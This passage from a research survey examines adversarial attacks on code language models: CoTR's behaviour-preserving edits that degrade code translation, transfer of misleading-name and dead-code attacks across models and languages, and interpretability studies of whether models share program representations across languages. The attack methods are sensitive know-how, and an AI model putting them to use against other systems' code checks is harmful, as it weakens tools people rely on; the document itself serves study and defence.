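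A model that translates a program can't ignore the code it reads, as it can with a retrieved example. Unlike Jha and Reddy, whose edits could break a program, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and improving syntactic adversarial robustness of pre-trained models for code translation*, allowed only changes that keep a program's behaviour and leave it easy to read. Their method, CoTR, has four rules:

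| Rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Loop | a `for` loop becomes a `while` loop |
| Expression | `a += b` becomes `a = a + b` |
| Permutation | the two branches of an `if` change places, and the condition is reversed |
| Condition | `a > b` becomes `b < a` |

CoTR applies every combination of the rules that fits a program, producing up to 15 altered versions. The attack succeeds if the translation of any version fails a test. Yang and colleagues tested it on 200 pairs of Java and Python functions, each with five test cases written by postgraduate students. They measured Pass@1, the share of first attempts that pass all the tests.

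The ten smaller models lost between 18% and 43% of their correct translations from Java to Python, and between 14% and 47% from Python to Java. Larger models generally did better. The table shows this for two that the researchers trained on the task and two that they only prompted. Each cell gives Pass@1 before and after the attack, with the relative loss in brackets.

| Model | Java to Python | Python to Java |
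|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7B | 80.5% → 71.0% (12%) | 78.5% → 68.0% (13%) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 79.5% → 70.5% (11%) | 77.5% → 65.0% (16%) |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 87.5% → 80.5% (8%) | 79.5% → 56.0% (30%) |
| GPT-4o | 90.5% → 83.0% (8%) | 85.5% → 70.0% (18%) |

These are oversensitivity errors in which a change to code in one language causes a mistake in the output in another. Unlike in the retrieval results, the altered program is still correct, so the model itself introduces the fault after reading an unfamiliar version of the same logic.

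When the original program does contain a fault, the target language partly determines whether the fault survives translation. In a separate experiment in *SoK*, a survey of security problems in AI coding tools, integer overflows disappeared when models translated C programs into Python, whose integers have no fixed size. SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into ordinary input, persisted across languages.

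CoTR's results describe the worst case. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, applied 51 behaviour-preserving edits to C programs before GPT-4o mini translated them into Rust, and most of the edits had little effect. But they didn't choose edits to mislead the model, and their system gave it compiler errors and differences in behaviour so it could try again. They also counted a translation as successful if any of five runs worked, whereas CoTR counts a program as a failure if any altered version fails. Given these differences, both results can easily be true of the same model.

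### Training against the attack

Yang and colleagues also trained the models to resist CoTR. They rewrote both programs in each training pair with the same four rules and added the versions that CodeBERT rated as most different from the originals. They combined this with adversarial training that slightly changes the numbers representing the input, not the program itself. The table averages Pass@1 over all 12 models they trained.

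| | Java to Python | Python to Java |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs, ordinary training | 62% | 53% |
| Original programs, CoTR training | 66% | 59% |
| Attacked programs, ordinary training | 47% | 40% |
| Attacked programs, CoTR training | 63% | 56% |

CoTR training added 15 to 17 points on attacked programs and 4 to 7 points on the originals, so some of the gain comes from better translation in general. Training on only the rewritten programs made CodeT5 much more robust, but lowered its score on the original Java programs from 76.0% to 69.5%.

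The models were trained on the same kinds of rewriting that the attack used, so the results give little evidence of how they would handle other kinds. The experiment also doesn't show that robustness learned in one language carries over to another, because the training pairs contained rewritten code in both.

### Newer models and the Qwen3 result

*SoK* repeated the CoTR test on six models from 2024 and 2025, again with 200 examples. The table gives Pass@1 before and after the changes, as a fraction averaged over five prompt wordings.

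| Model | Java to Python | Python to Java |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.862 → 0.796 | 0.803 → 0.748 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.824 → 0.760 | 0.746 → 0.697 |
| GPT-4o | 0.891 → 0.839 | 0.798 → 0.752 |
| o3 | 0.889 → 0.784 | 0.821 → 0.740 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.852 → 0.739 | 0.795 → 0.716 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.880 → 0.765 | 0.558 → 0.384 |

Except for Qwen3 when translating into Java, the models lost between 6% and 13% of their correct answers, less than most of the older models had. The survey's altered programs came from the released CoTR data, so the attack may not have searched for each new model's weak points. That could be why GPT-4o lost only 6% from Python to Java in the survey, compared with 18% in the test by Yang and colleagues. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than Claude, Llama and GPT-4o in both directions, so longer reasoning didn't protect them from these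 edits.

Java was the harder language for every model to write. This fits the finding in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Code Translation Techniques* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) that translation direction matters most between languages with different type systems. A translator from Python to Java often has to work out types that aren't written in the original program.

Qwen3's gap is much too large for that explanation. On unaltered programs, it scored 0.880 from Java to Python but 0.558 from Python to Java, a gap of 32 points, while the other five models had gaps of 6 to 9 points. From these scores alone, one might conclude that Qwen3 understands Java much better than Python, or that it can barely write Java.

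*SoK* traces the problem to the format of the answers. For translations into Java, the prompt required a single `static` function without a surrounding class. Unlike the other models, Qwen3 systematically broke such formatting rules. Java programmers normally put functions inside a class, so a translation could be correct Java and still fail every test. Giving Qwen3 a few examples of the required format reduced the problem.

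The format also makes Qwen3's robustness hard to judge. Its Python-to-Java score fell from 0.558 to 0.384 when the programs were altered, a relative loss of 31%. (The survey reports 38.3%, perhaps because it averaged the losses for the five prompts.) If Qwen3 had broken the format equally often with original and altered programs, both scores would have been too low by about the same proportion, and the relative loss would have been roughly right. But 31% is far more than the 13% loss from Java to Python. The altered programs must have caused more format errors, more translation errors or both, and the published scores don't separate them.

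Weiss and colleagues traced some of their failures to a similar cause. GPT-4o mini sometimes turned a C macro, a named piece of text that the compiler pastes into a program, into a Rust function. The testing tool then couldn't find a C function of the same name. Researchers who compare languages should therefore count programs that the test can't load separately from programs that run and give the wrong result. For Qwen3, a short script that removed the unwanted class before testing might have recovered many of the missing points.

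## Do models hold programs in a form shared across languages?

Some models seem to hold simple functions in a form shared across languages. This could explain why three models misread Bernstein and colleagues' flawed functions in C, Rust and Go as well as in Python, but most of the evidence for a shared form comes from models writing correct code, not from models misreading code.

A representation shared across languages can cause a model to make the same mistake in each of them, depending on what the representation contains. For the vowel counter without the `u`, a model might represent the topic (counting vowels), the algorithm, or the actual computation (2 for "guava"). If its representations of the Python and Go versions share only the topic or the algorithm, the model may well answer 3 for both, and the attack will transfer. If they share the computation and the model uses it, the answer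 will be 2 for both.

### Three ways to look inside a model

A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a vector that the next layer takes as input. A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it processes text, including these hidden states.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some fact from a model's hidden states, without changing the model. To test whether a model tracks a variable, they record the hidden states on many programs, along with the variable's true values, and train the probe on part of the data. High accuracy on the rest shows that the hidden states contain enough information to work out the value. But the probe may be what works out the value, and the model may not use the information when it answers.

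Decoding intermediate layers requires no training. A model normally multiplies its last hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. A technique known as the logit lens applies the same step to an earlier layer:

probabilities at layer n = softmax(output matrix × hidden state after layer n)

The result shows which tokens the hidden state is closest to partway through processing. For example, it can show that the state resembles an English word while the model is processing Python. But it can't detect ideas that no single token expresses, and a word that appears partway through may have no effect on the output.

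An intervention changes the activations while the model is running. Researchers might set some of them to zero, or add the difference between the hidden states for two contrasting inputs. If the output changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size doesn't have that effect, the altered activations can influence the output. This is stronger evidence than the other two methods provide, but the model may not rely on the same activations when it runs normally.

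### Tracking what a program does

*Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used probes to look for a computation inside a network. Jin and Rinard trained a network with 350 million parameters on 500,000 random programs in Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs used five commands, such as `move` and `turnLeft`, and had no loops or conditions. Each program in the training text came after five pairs of grids, each pair showing the grid before and after the program ran. By the end of training, the network wrote a correct program for 92.4% of new sets of grids.

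Jin and Rinard trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict where a robot was partway through a program, which direction it faced, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. The model's training text never showed the robot's position at that point. The best probe scored 82.3%, the geometric mean of its accuracy on the three predictions.

Jin and Rinard tested whether the hidden states contained only a list of the commands so far, which the probe had learned to carry out. They gave the commands new meanings, calculated where the robot would have gone, and trained new probes to predict that from the same hidden states. If the states held only a list of commands, the new meanings should have been about as easy to learn as the real ones.

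| Probe | Real meanings | Left and right swapped | All five meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| Small network, one layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Small network, two layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe was less accurate with the new meanings, so the results can't be explained entirely by the network storing a list of commands. But the strongest probe still reached 76.1% with meanings the network had never encountered, so the probe itself may compute much of what gives it 82.3% with the real ones. The six-point gap probably understates what the network represents, since a probe can also derive the altered path from the real one. For example, when left and right are swapped, a path without obstacles becomes its mirror image.

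This is good evidence that a network can represent part of what a program computes, not only the program's topic. But it comes from one toy language, so it can't show whether two languages share the representation. The network was also tracking programs as it wrote them, which may be easier than reading a program in which someone else has planted a flaw.

### Shared words

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) propose that language models convert different kinds of input, including Chinese text, arithmetic, images and code, into one shared space in their middle layers, which they call a semantic hub. They argue that the main language of the training data, usually English, structures this space. Their measurements on code cover only Python and the model Llama-2.

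In a Python list, another item follows a comma, but in an English list the next word might be "and". At 6,923 such commas in Python lists, the logit lens gave "and" a higher probability in the middle layers than the token that actually followed. The effect was weaker for "or" and "not". In the final layers, the correct Python token became more probable. Similarly, when Llama-2 was about to fill in an argument of a function call, its representations in the early and middle layers were closer to the argument's general role, such as `end`, than to the particular value.

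Wu and colleagues also intervened on Python's `range`, which produces a series of numbers. At layer 17 of Llama-2, they added the difference between the model's vectors for "start" and "end". In up to 67% of 159 cases, the model then wrote `range(0, end)` instead of `range(end)`. English words can therefore influence how the model writes Python. But `range(0, 5)` and `range(5)` produce the same numbers, so the intervention changed the form of the code without changing what it computes.

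In *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025) had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate code between C, C++, C#, Java, JavaScript, PHP and Python. In the first half of the layers, English words and programming keywords had almost no probability. Their probability rose sharply from about layer 15, and then the correct token overtook them. In a separate example, CodeLlama translated a Java loop into Rust, which writes a range as two dots. The intermediate layers produced "range", "until" and "interval", which are not keywords in either language but fit the meaning.

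Of the individual programming languages, the one the model was writing appeared most strongly, followed by C++ and C#. Kargaran and colleagues conclude that popular languages like these are close to the model's shared space. But C++ and C# also have some of the longest keyword lists, so more words count as belonging to them.

Kargaran and colleagues then measured how closely a program's hidden state resembles that of its translation. They took 581 snippets, each available in all seven languages, and counted how often a snippet was more similar to its own translation than to any non-matching snippet. Just before the last layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average.

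This evidence for a shared form is weaker than it looks because the translations use the same variable names as the originals. A snippet with variables called `matrix` and `row` might match its translation because of those names alone. The scores also kept rising through nearly all the layers instead of peaking in the middle, where Wu and colleagues place the hub. Repeating the measurement with different random names in each language would show how much of the similarity depends on the names.

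### Shared neurons

If languages share a representation, they should also share neurons, the individual units inside each layer. Kargaran and colleagues looked for neurons that were active mainly in one or two of 11 programming languages and English, switched them off and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language. In Llama 3.1, they found neurons that mattered mostly to a single language for many of the languages, but not for Java or C#. In CodeLlama, they found clear examples only for English. They suggest that CodeLlama's programming languages share most of their neurons because the model was trained heavily on code.

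The method may have been bad at finding the right neurons. Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and asked the model to write programs, with three attempts at each. Switching off the supposed JavaScript neurons raised its JavaScript score from 40.9% to 47.1%. Switching off the supposed Python neurons lowered its Python score from 46.3% to 42.8% and its JavaScript score much further, from 40.9% to 26.0%.

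Yin and colleagues therefore developed another measure, which multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient to estimate how much the neuron matters to the model's predictions. They used it on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with C++, Java, Python, Go and JavaScript. Switching off the neurons it selected for a language sharply reduced performance in that language and had little effect on the others. These neurons made up less than 0.7% of the total in Llama and less than 0.5% in Qwen. Both models thus have some neurons that matter mainly to one language, but so few that much of the rest of the network could be shared across languages.

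In both models, the middle layers were the least affected by changes to wording and syntax, and contained the least detail about syntax. Yin and colleagues call them "concept layers". Their results support a representation shared across languages, but one that discards syntactic detail might also discard a small flaw such as a reversed condition.

*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) cites two other relevant findings in its overview of related work. North and colleagues (2025) found components that convey information about variable types in three programming languages. Naganna and colleagues (2026) studied arithmetic in symbols, text and Python, and corrected some of a model's errors by copying activations from one format to another. The second finding is more useful for studying transfer because it connects shared activations to errors.

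### Moving a function into another language

Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*. They asked models to write simple functions, such as one that adds up the digits of a number, in ten programming languages. Every prompt described the task and ended with the same formatting instructions. Once the model had processed the prompt, the researchers prevented it from attending to the parts that specified the task. Some models could still write the correct program, so their activations at the formatting instructions must have contained the information needed to write it.

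Christensen and colleagues hypothesised that these activations are roughly a sum:

activations ≈ common part + function part + language part

Suppose a researcher takes the activations for "multiply the digits, in Rust" and subtracts those for "add the digits, in Rust". The common part and the Rust part cancel, leaving the difference between the two functions. The researcher can average this difference over several languages and add the average to the activations for "add the digits, in Java". If the hypothesis is right, the model will write a Java function that multiplies the digits.

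The interventions worked well in Gemma-4-31B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, Qwen3.6-27B and RWKV-7 13B. Differences calculated without the target language generally had most of the effect of differences calculated from that language alone. The same procedure failed in Pythia, an older model with little training on code.

The researchers chose the first three models from 26 because those models performed best without the description, and used only functions that the models could write without it. The results show that some models have a shared form for four short functions on digits. The same interventions mostly failed in Mistral-Small-3.2, although that model may store the information elsewhere.

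In another experiment, the researchers gave a model one program in one language, then copied the resulting activations into a prompt that asked for a different language and contained no example. Two of the functions had an unusual step. `kanex` adds 1 to every digit before summing them, and `faromin` does the same but counts repeated digits only once. Like Bernstein and colleagues' flawed functions, they are variations on a familiar algorithm. The table shows how many of the programs the model then wrote were correct when the activations came from one example and when they were averaged over examples in several languages.

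| Model | `kanex`, one example | `kanex`, average | `faromin`, one example | `faromin`, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 42 of 50 | 0 of 10 | 54 of 64 | 1 of 10 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 69 of 71 | 9 of 10 | 27 of 32 | 4 of 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 26 of 27 | 10 of 10 | 13 of 13 | 7 of 8 |
| RWKV-7 13B | 81 of 81 | 9 of 10 | 71 of 71 | 8 of 10 |

With one example, the unusual step usually carried over to another language, so the activations can carry more than the identity of a well-known algorithm. With the average, however, Gemma-4-31B left out the unusual step in `kanex` and wrote a plain digit sum in all ten languages. The averaging caused this error, although a model that had encoded `kanex` as a plain digit sum would make the same one. The other three models nearly always got `kanex` right.

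For the Gemma and Qwen models, the one-example columns include only cases where the model could still write the function after losing access to the example. For `kanex` on Gemma-4-31B, this was true of 50 of 90 language combinations, compared with 87 of 90 for a function that subtracts the smallest digit from the largest. If the model wrote a plain digit sum in the other 40, it drops the unusual step much more often than the table suggests.

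The function and language parts also aren't completely separate from the way a program is written. Christensen and colleagues tried to make Gemma-4-26B-A4B write recursive JavaScript by using activations from a recursive Haskell program, but the model wrote code that processed the digits as a list. When asked in words to use recursion, it wrote an ordinary recursive function.

Finally, they trained models on nine Python examples of a function with an invented name, and the models could then write it in several other languages. Pythia, however, learned it only in Python. One of these functions, `vantril`, just counts the different digits in a number, so the models may have learned a new name for something they already knew. That would still require a link between languages, but a simpler one than transferring a new computation learned in Python would.

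### The same programs in 19 languages

These methods require access to a model's activations, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models. Outsiders can still compare a model's answers to the same questions in different programming languages. For *CRUXEval-X*, Xu, Cao and colleagues (2024) used language models to translate short Python functions into 18 other languages and ran tests to check the translations. They kept 500 functions and asked 24 models to predict the output for a given input, or an input for a given output.

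The function in the published example is named `f`, so a model has little information about it besides the code. The table shows the share of correct output predictions for five of the models.

| Model | Python | Best language | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.4% | 77.6% (JavaScript) | 70.8% (Racket) |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 66.8% | 68.0% (Go) | 58.8% (Shell) |
| GPT-4o mini | 61.6% | 64.2% (PHP) | 54.0% (Java) |
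| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 57.2% | 57.8% (Swift) | 43.2% (C++) |
| Qwen2-Instruct 72B | 51.2% | 53.6% (Go) | 38.2% (Java) |

The more accurate of these models are also more consistent across languages. The gap between the best and worst language is 7 points for GPT-4o and 15 for Qwen2. Some of the low scores may have little to do with understanding. Qwen2 predicted inputs correctly for 50.0% of the Java functions, about as often as in other languages, so its low score for predicting Java outputs could come from the format of its answers.

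As with robustness scores, averages can be similar across languages even when the errors fall on different functions. In one example from Xu and colleagues, changing the language from Python to C++ turns a correct answer into a wrong one. They also report a significant positive correlation between JavaScript and TypeScript, which are closely related, and a weaker one between Racket and other languages.

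Phi-1 and Phi-1.5, which Xu and colleagues describe as trained only on Python, predicted between 16% and 26% of outputs correctly in other languages, compared with 25.6% in Python. Something the models learned from Python must help in other languages, although familiar symbols such as `+` and `[0]` could account for part of this. The models' results for predicting inputs are more erratic. Phi-1.5 scored 25.8% in Python, 34.4% in Shell and 1.4% in Ruby, although Ruby looks much more like Python than Shell does. These scores probably depend heavily on answer formats and on how easy the inputs are to guess.

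Additional Python training also didn't create much of a gap between languages. CodeLlama-Python 34B, which had this training, predicted 43.8% of outputs correctly in Python and an average of 43.4% across all 19 languages. If it had learned to trace programs separately in each language, it would probably have had a clearer advantage in Python.

### Looking inside a model that has been fooled

None of these studies applied probes, layer decoding or interventions to an adversarial program and its translation. A researcher could train a probe on ordinary functions to predict the value they return, then apply it while a model reads the vowel counter that omits `u` in Python and in Go. If the probe found 2 for "guava" in both languages but the model answered 3, the hidden states would contain enough information for the correct answer, but the model would be failing to use it. If the probe found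 3 in both, the model might have replaced the code's behaviour with that of the familiar function. A control like Jin and Rinard's would be necessary, because a powerful probe might calculate the result itself.

An intervention could test whether recognising the algorithm causes the mistake. The researcher would use correct Python functions to estimate how a model's activations change when it recognises a vowel counter, then subtract that change while the model reads the flawed Go version. If the model then answered 2, and a random change of the same size didn't have this effect, the error would be at least partly due to a form of recognition shared by Python and Go.

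## What does transfer show about semantics and syntax?

When an attack still works after translation, the mistake can't depend entirely on one language's keywords. But the model is still getting the computation wrong, so transfer doesn't show that it follows the program's logic. On their conference slides, Bernstein and colleagues conclude that the weakness is "semantic, not syntactic". Translation replaced the Python keywords, punctuation and layout of their altered functions, yet the three models still misread most of the programs. The cause must therefore be something the translation kept, which they take to be the meaning a model attaches to a familiar algorithm.

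Wang and colleagues also attacked models in several languages, but they drew nearly the opposite conclusion, that code-search models "prioritize superficial lexical matching over semantic reasoning". The two conclusions are compatible because one attack changes what an algorithm computes and the other changes only names. So we can't tell what kind of weakness an attack exploits just from its success in many languages.

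### What "semantic" means here

According to the slides, a model that sees familiar code retrieves a "semantic template". The template is semantic in the sense that it concerns the function's purpose, but a model that gives the n-th prime for the altered prime function has got the execution semantics wrong. Bernstein and colleagues don't claim otherwise. Their paper describes models as skipping local reasoning, and their last slide lists "semantics-aware code understanding" as a future goal.

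"Not syntactic" is too strong if it covers more than surface syntax. A Python loop usually becomes a C loop with the same test inside and the same `return` at the end, so the two syntax trees have much the same shape. A model that matched these shapes without any notion of a prime number could make the same mistake in both languages. Some translations changed the structure, for instance by using a `switch` statement, but the paper doesn't report their results separately.

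The evidence that models answer from a template is better in Python than in the other languages. When Bernstein and colleagues searched for flaws, they looked for cases where the model predicted what the program would have done with the unaltered function, but in the translation test any wrong answer lowered the score. One of the paper's examples, an altered version of a function that finds the longest part of a text without a repeated letter, doesn't fit the template explanation. In "pwwkew" that part has three letters, so a model answering from memory should answer 3. According to the paper, models answer 4, and 3 is the correct answer for the altered function. This may be a slip in the paper, or the models may have made a different kind of mistake.

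### Five explanations and their predictions

At least five explanations are possible for how a model arrives at its answer:

- Keyword memory: the model has tied its answers to the particular words and punctuation of one language.
- Reliance on identifiers: it answers from the names that the programmer chose.
- Shared templates: it recognises a vowel counter as the same algorithm in any language.
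- Separate templates: it has learned what a vowel counter looks like in Python and, independently, what one looks like in C.
- Step-by-step tracing: it works out what each statement does.

The table shows what each explanation predicts for an attack translated from Python. "Yes" means the model should make the same mistake in the new language. The last column assumes random names and, for an invented language, a prompt that explains its rules.

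| Explanation | Renaming attack, names kept | Altered algorithm, names kept | Altered algorithm, random names | The same in a rare or invented language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword memory | No | No | No | No |
| Reliance on identifiers | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Shared templates | Little effect in any language | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the algorithm is still recognisable |
| Separate templates | Little effect in any language | Yes, in common languages | Yes, in common languages | No |
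| Step-by-step tracing | No effect in any language | No effect in any language | No effect in any language | No effect in any language |
| Tested? | Only with new names found for each language | Yes, in C, Rust and Go | Only in Python | Not in the experiment with C, Rust and Go |

The second column is strong evidence against keyword memory as the main explanation. It is also evidence against tracing, at least for these three models and ten functions, because a model that reliably traced the code would have detected the flaws in Python too. Identifiers alone can't explain the Python results, since most of the drop in accuracy remained when the names were random.

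Shared and separate templates predict the same results for common languages and differ only in the last column, so the translation experiment cannot establish that models share an abstract template across languages. Even a positive result in an invented language would need careful interpretation, because a model might rewrite the program in Python as part of its reasoning and then be fooled by the Python version. That would show that the model can translate, but not that one template covers both languages.

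A real model may also use several of these methods. It could trace an unfamiliar function, recognise a familiar one, and fall back on names when the code is long. Averaging results over many programs would hide this mixture.

### Two ways to misread a result

Transfer has opposite implications for the two kinds of attack. If the misleading name `load_fast` fooled a model in both a Python function and its Go translation, the two programs might share nothing relevant except two English words. Transfer of a renaming attack is therefore evidence that the model relies on surface form, not that it understands semantics.

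The other problem is that a model may need some skill in a language to make the expected mistake. Suppose it doesn't recognise the altered prime function in an obscure language and gives a wrong answer other than the n-th prime. The expected mistake has disappeared only because the model understands less, but if the researcher counts every wrong answer, the result looks like successful transfer. The models' scores on the control programs suggest that this problem is limited in C, Rust and Go, but lack of skill could easily decide the result in a rare or invented language.

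### Why attacks transfer at all

The best-known explanation for transfer between models comes from work on images. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that networks rely on clues that predict the right answer in ordinary data but that an attacker can easily reverse. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two possible answers, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful but fragile if

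average of y · f(x) > 0 on ordinary inputs

average of the lowest y · f(x′) < 0 over the allowed edits x′

Suppose that half of 100 methods sort something (y = +1) and the others don't (y = −1). Let f be +1 if a method has a variable called `array` and −1 if it doesn't. If f matches y for 80 of the methods, the average of y × f is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the name is a useful clue. But an attacker who can rename any variable can make f differ from y in every method, which lowers the average to −1.

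Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by altering photographs slightly so that a network misclassified them, then labelling each one with the wrong class the network had given it. The labels looked incorrect to people, yet networks trained on these photographs still did well on ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10, a standard set with ten classes, they classified 63.3% correctly when the researchers had chosen the wrong classes at random, compared with 95.3% after normal training. The alterations must have contained real information about the classes that people couldn't see.

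This would also explain transfer, because networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same fragile clues. In a further test, five network designs were trained on a version of the altered photographs in which each class had a fixed wrong label. The designs that learned most from these photographs were also the ones the original attack fooled most often.

Renaming attacks on code fit this account well, since the name changes and the correct answer doesn't. Altering the algorithm changes the correct answer, but the code still looks like a vowel test. In both cases, a clue that works on ordinary programs stops working. If the clue appears in both Python and C, the attack can transfer between them even if the model understands neither program.

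Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) object in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that fragile features are useful mainly for one way of training. They gave networks only the fragile features of photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, another standard set. The networks kept about 65% of their normal accuracy with ordinary labelled training, but only 14% with diffusion training, in which a network learns to restore noisy pictures. Networks given only robust features kept 88% and 86%, respectively. Attacks made for one training method also hardly worked against networks trained by another.

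If the same holds for code, attacks might transfer because models have learned in similar ways from similar data. Bernstein and colleagues attribute their attacks' success on several models to shared training data, but they didn't test this, and could hardly have done so because they can't inspect the commercial models' training data.

### Transfer between code models

Attacks on code carry over between quite different models, though the strength of the evidence varies. In *Transfer Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models on Coding Tasks*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested large language models on Python functions that other researchers had altered to fool a small network. The alterations included new variable names, print statements and branches that never run. The large models had to choose each function's name from a list of 500, which is easier than naming it freely. The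 attack's success rate on GPT-4 was at least 21%.

Adding examples of altered code or instructions for undoing the changes to the prompt reduced the attack's success rate on GPT-4 to 14%, and a prompt written by a language model reduced it to 4%. By contrast, a warning did not change average accuracy on Bernstein and colleagues' altered algorithms. This may be because the two attacks require different precautions. A model can follow a rule to ignore any branch that begins with `if False`, but to find a missing `u` it has to check the letters.

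Li and Tang (2025), in *A Small Leak Sinks All*, report success rates of up to 64% against large code models for attacks built with the small models CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder. Their method inserts harmless-looking code, such as unused variables, comments and loops that never run. (One of the insertions, `print("")`, does change behaviour slightly, because it prints an empty line.)

These results provide little evidence about semantics. One of the two tasks was to identify a program's author, which depends on style, so a model could reasonably change its answer when an unused variable is added in an unfamiliar style. The other task was to detect defects in C programs, and the three small models were right only 44% to 59% of the time on unaltered programs. Many of their correct answers may therefore have been lucky guesses that almost any edit could change. Random insertions also achieved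 about two-thirds of the full method's success rate against the small models on author identification, and about half on defect detection.

Li and Tang's comparison of weak points is more informative. The places where an insertion had the most effect differed greatly between models, with correlations below 0.1 for most pairs. But inserting branches and loops that never run worked against all three models. So the models shared a weakness to certain kinds of edit, not to edits at particular places in a program. Similarly, in a renaming attack, the same kinds of names might work in two languages but on different functions.

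### Could separate templates be enough?

Textbooks and websites publish the same standard algorithms in many languages. A model could learn a primality test in Python from Python code and one in C from C code, without connecting the two. An altered test would then fool it in both languages, and the results in C, Rust and Go would be much the same as they are now.

Templates learned separately in each language could produce these numbers. Bernstein and colleagues selected ten altered functions that fooled GPT-4o in Python, so the model presumably had a Python template for each. If it had also learned eight of the ten templates in C, and read the other two functions correctly there, about 80% of the Python drop would remain after translation, close to the 79% measured. Comparing individual functions would also show that many fooled the model in both languages, because algorithms that are common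 in Python tend to be common in C.

Algorithms that are common in only one language would make a better test. For example, C programmers often write their own function to turn a string of digits into a number, while Python programmers normally call `int`. If a model had a separate template for each language, an altered version of this function should mislead it more in C than in Python. If it had one template for both, the gap should be smaller.

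Bernstein and colleagues compared two kinds of familiar Python code. Their program made 1,000 attempts to create working flaws, with one alteration per attempt, for textbook algorithms and for code resembling real projects. It found 81 in one group and 88 in the other. If memory of textbook code caused the mistakes, textbook algorithms should have produced clearly more. But a language model wrote both kinds of code, so even the realistic functions were probably of a type familiar to that model.

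Research on shared neurons and activations makes a common template more plausible, especially the experiments in which researchers moved a function from one language to another inside a model. But this research didn't use adversarial programs, and a model could use a common template for some functions and separate templates for others.

### Separating names from logic in one language

Researchers can tell some of these explanations apart without translating anything. In an early example, Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used the fact that Python lets a programmer reassign the names of built-in functions:

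```python
len, print = print, len
```

If a line of Python swaps the names `len` and `print`, then `len` prints and `print` measures length. In one study, researchers put a swap of this kind before each of 1,000 functions from public Python projects. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to two versions of the function's body, one that used the swapped names correctly and one that used them in the ordinary way, which was now wrong. Every model in the main test, including several versions of GPT-3, gave the wrong version a higher probability every time. In some model families, the gap was wider for larger models.

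A model that can follow the swap might still give the correct version a low probability, because that version is also extremely unusual text. Chat models were therefore shown both versions and asked to pick the correct one. Two Claude models were right 10% to 18% of the time, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right less than 4% of the time, compared with about 50% for random guessing. The models were evidently following the usual meanings of the names, even though the code had just changed them.

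All these models are now old, and the test used only Python. But it suggests that the built-in names that the random-name test of the altered algorithms left unchanged may matter. These names are neither keywords nor ordinary identifiers, and models can depend on them heavily.

Le and colleagues changed only the names chosen by the programmer, in four ways. The table gives the average share of outputs that GPT-4o, Qwen3-Coder, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick predicted correctly on the first attempt.

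| Names | Competition programs | Longer Python classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 85% |
| Numbered placeholders, such as `var1` | 83% | 81% |
| Names that look almost identical | 76% | 76% |
| Terms from an unrelated field, such as medicine | 81% | 83% |
| Misleading names | 87% | 81% |

Models were less accurate with new names than with the original ones in 31 of 32 comparisons. The paper's abstract reports consistent reductions, but its conclusion calls such results "largely invariant". The abstract is closer to the data, although many of the drops are small and the test included only 96 competition programs and 37 classes.

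Misleading names did the least damage in the competition programs, lowering accuracy by 3 points, while names that looked alike lowered it by 14. If the models mainly took a program's meaning from its names, misleading names should have done the most damage. This suggests that the models used names largely to tell variables apart. People would also struggle with a page of nearly identical names, and their mistakes wouldn't show that they had misunderstood the algorithm.

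Names can also help a model recall a particular answer. Le and colleagues gave the programs new inputs with different correct outputs, then counted how often a model still answered with the old output from the dataset. With the original names, GPT-4o did this for 13 competition programs and Llama 4 Maverick for 9. With misleading names, the counts fell to 2 and 3. Repeating a stored output is narrower than template recognition, because a model that knows an algorithm can apply it to any input.

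The summaries give some support to template recognition. After renaming, the average score for summaries of the classes fell from 87 to 68 out of 100, but for the competition programs it fell only from 81 to 77. The models could still tell that one function turned a text into a palindrome, for example. Names in the competition programs are typically only about two characters long, so there was less information to lose. Even so, models can evidently identify many algorithms from the code alone, which they would have to do to fall for an altered algorithm with random names. (GPT-4o scored all the summaries, including its own.)

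### The case for semantic understanding

Someone who credits models with semantic understanding could reply that these are mistakes of attention. A programmer who skims code that checks for vowels may overlook a missing `u`, but that wouldn't mean the programmer doesn't understand Python. On this view, a model can follow the logic but often doesn't when the code looks familiar, and the attacks measure that habit rather than the limit of its ability.

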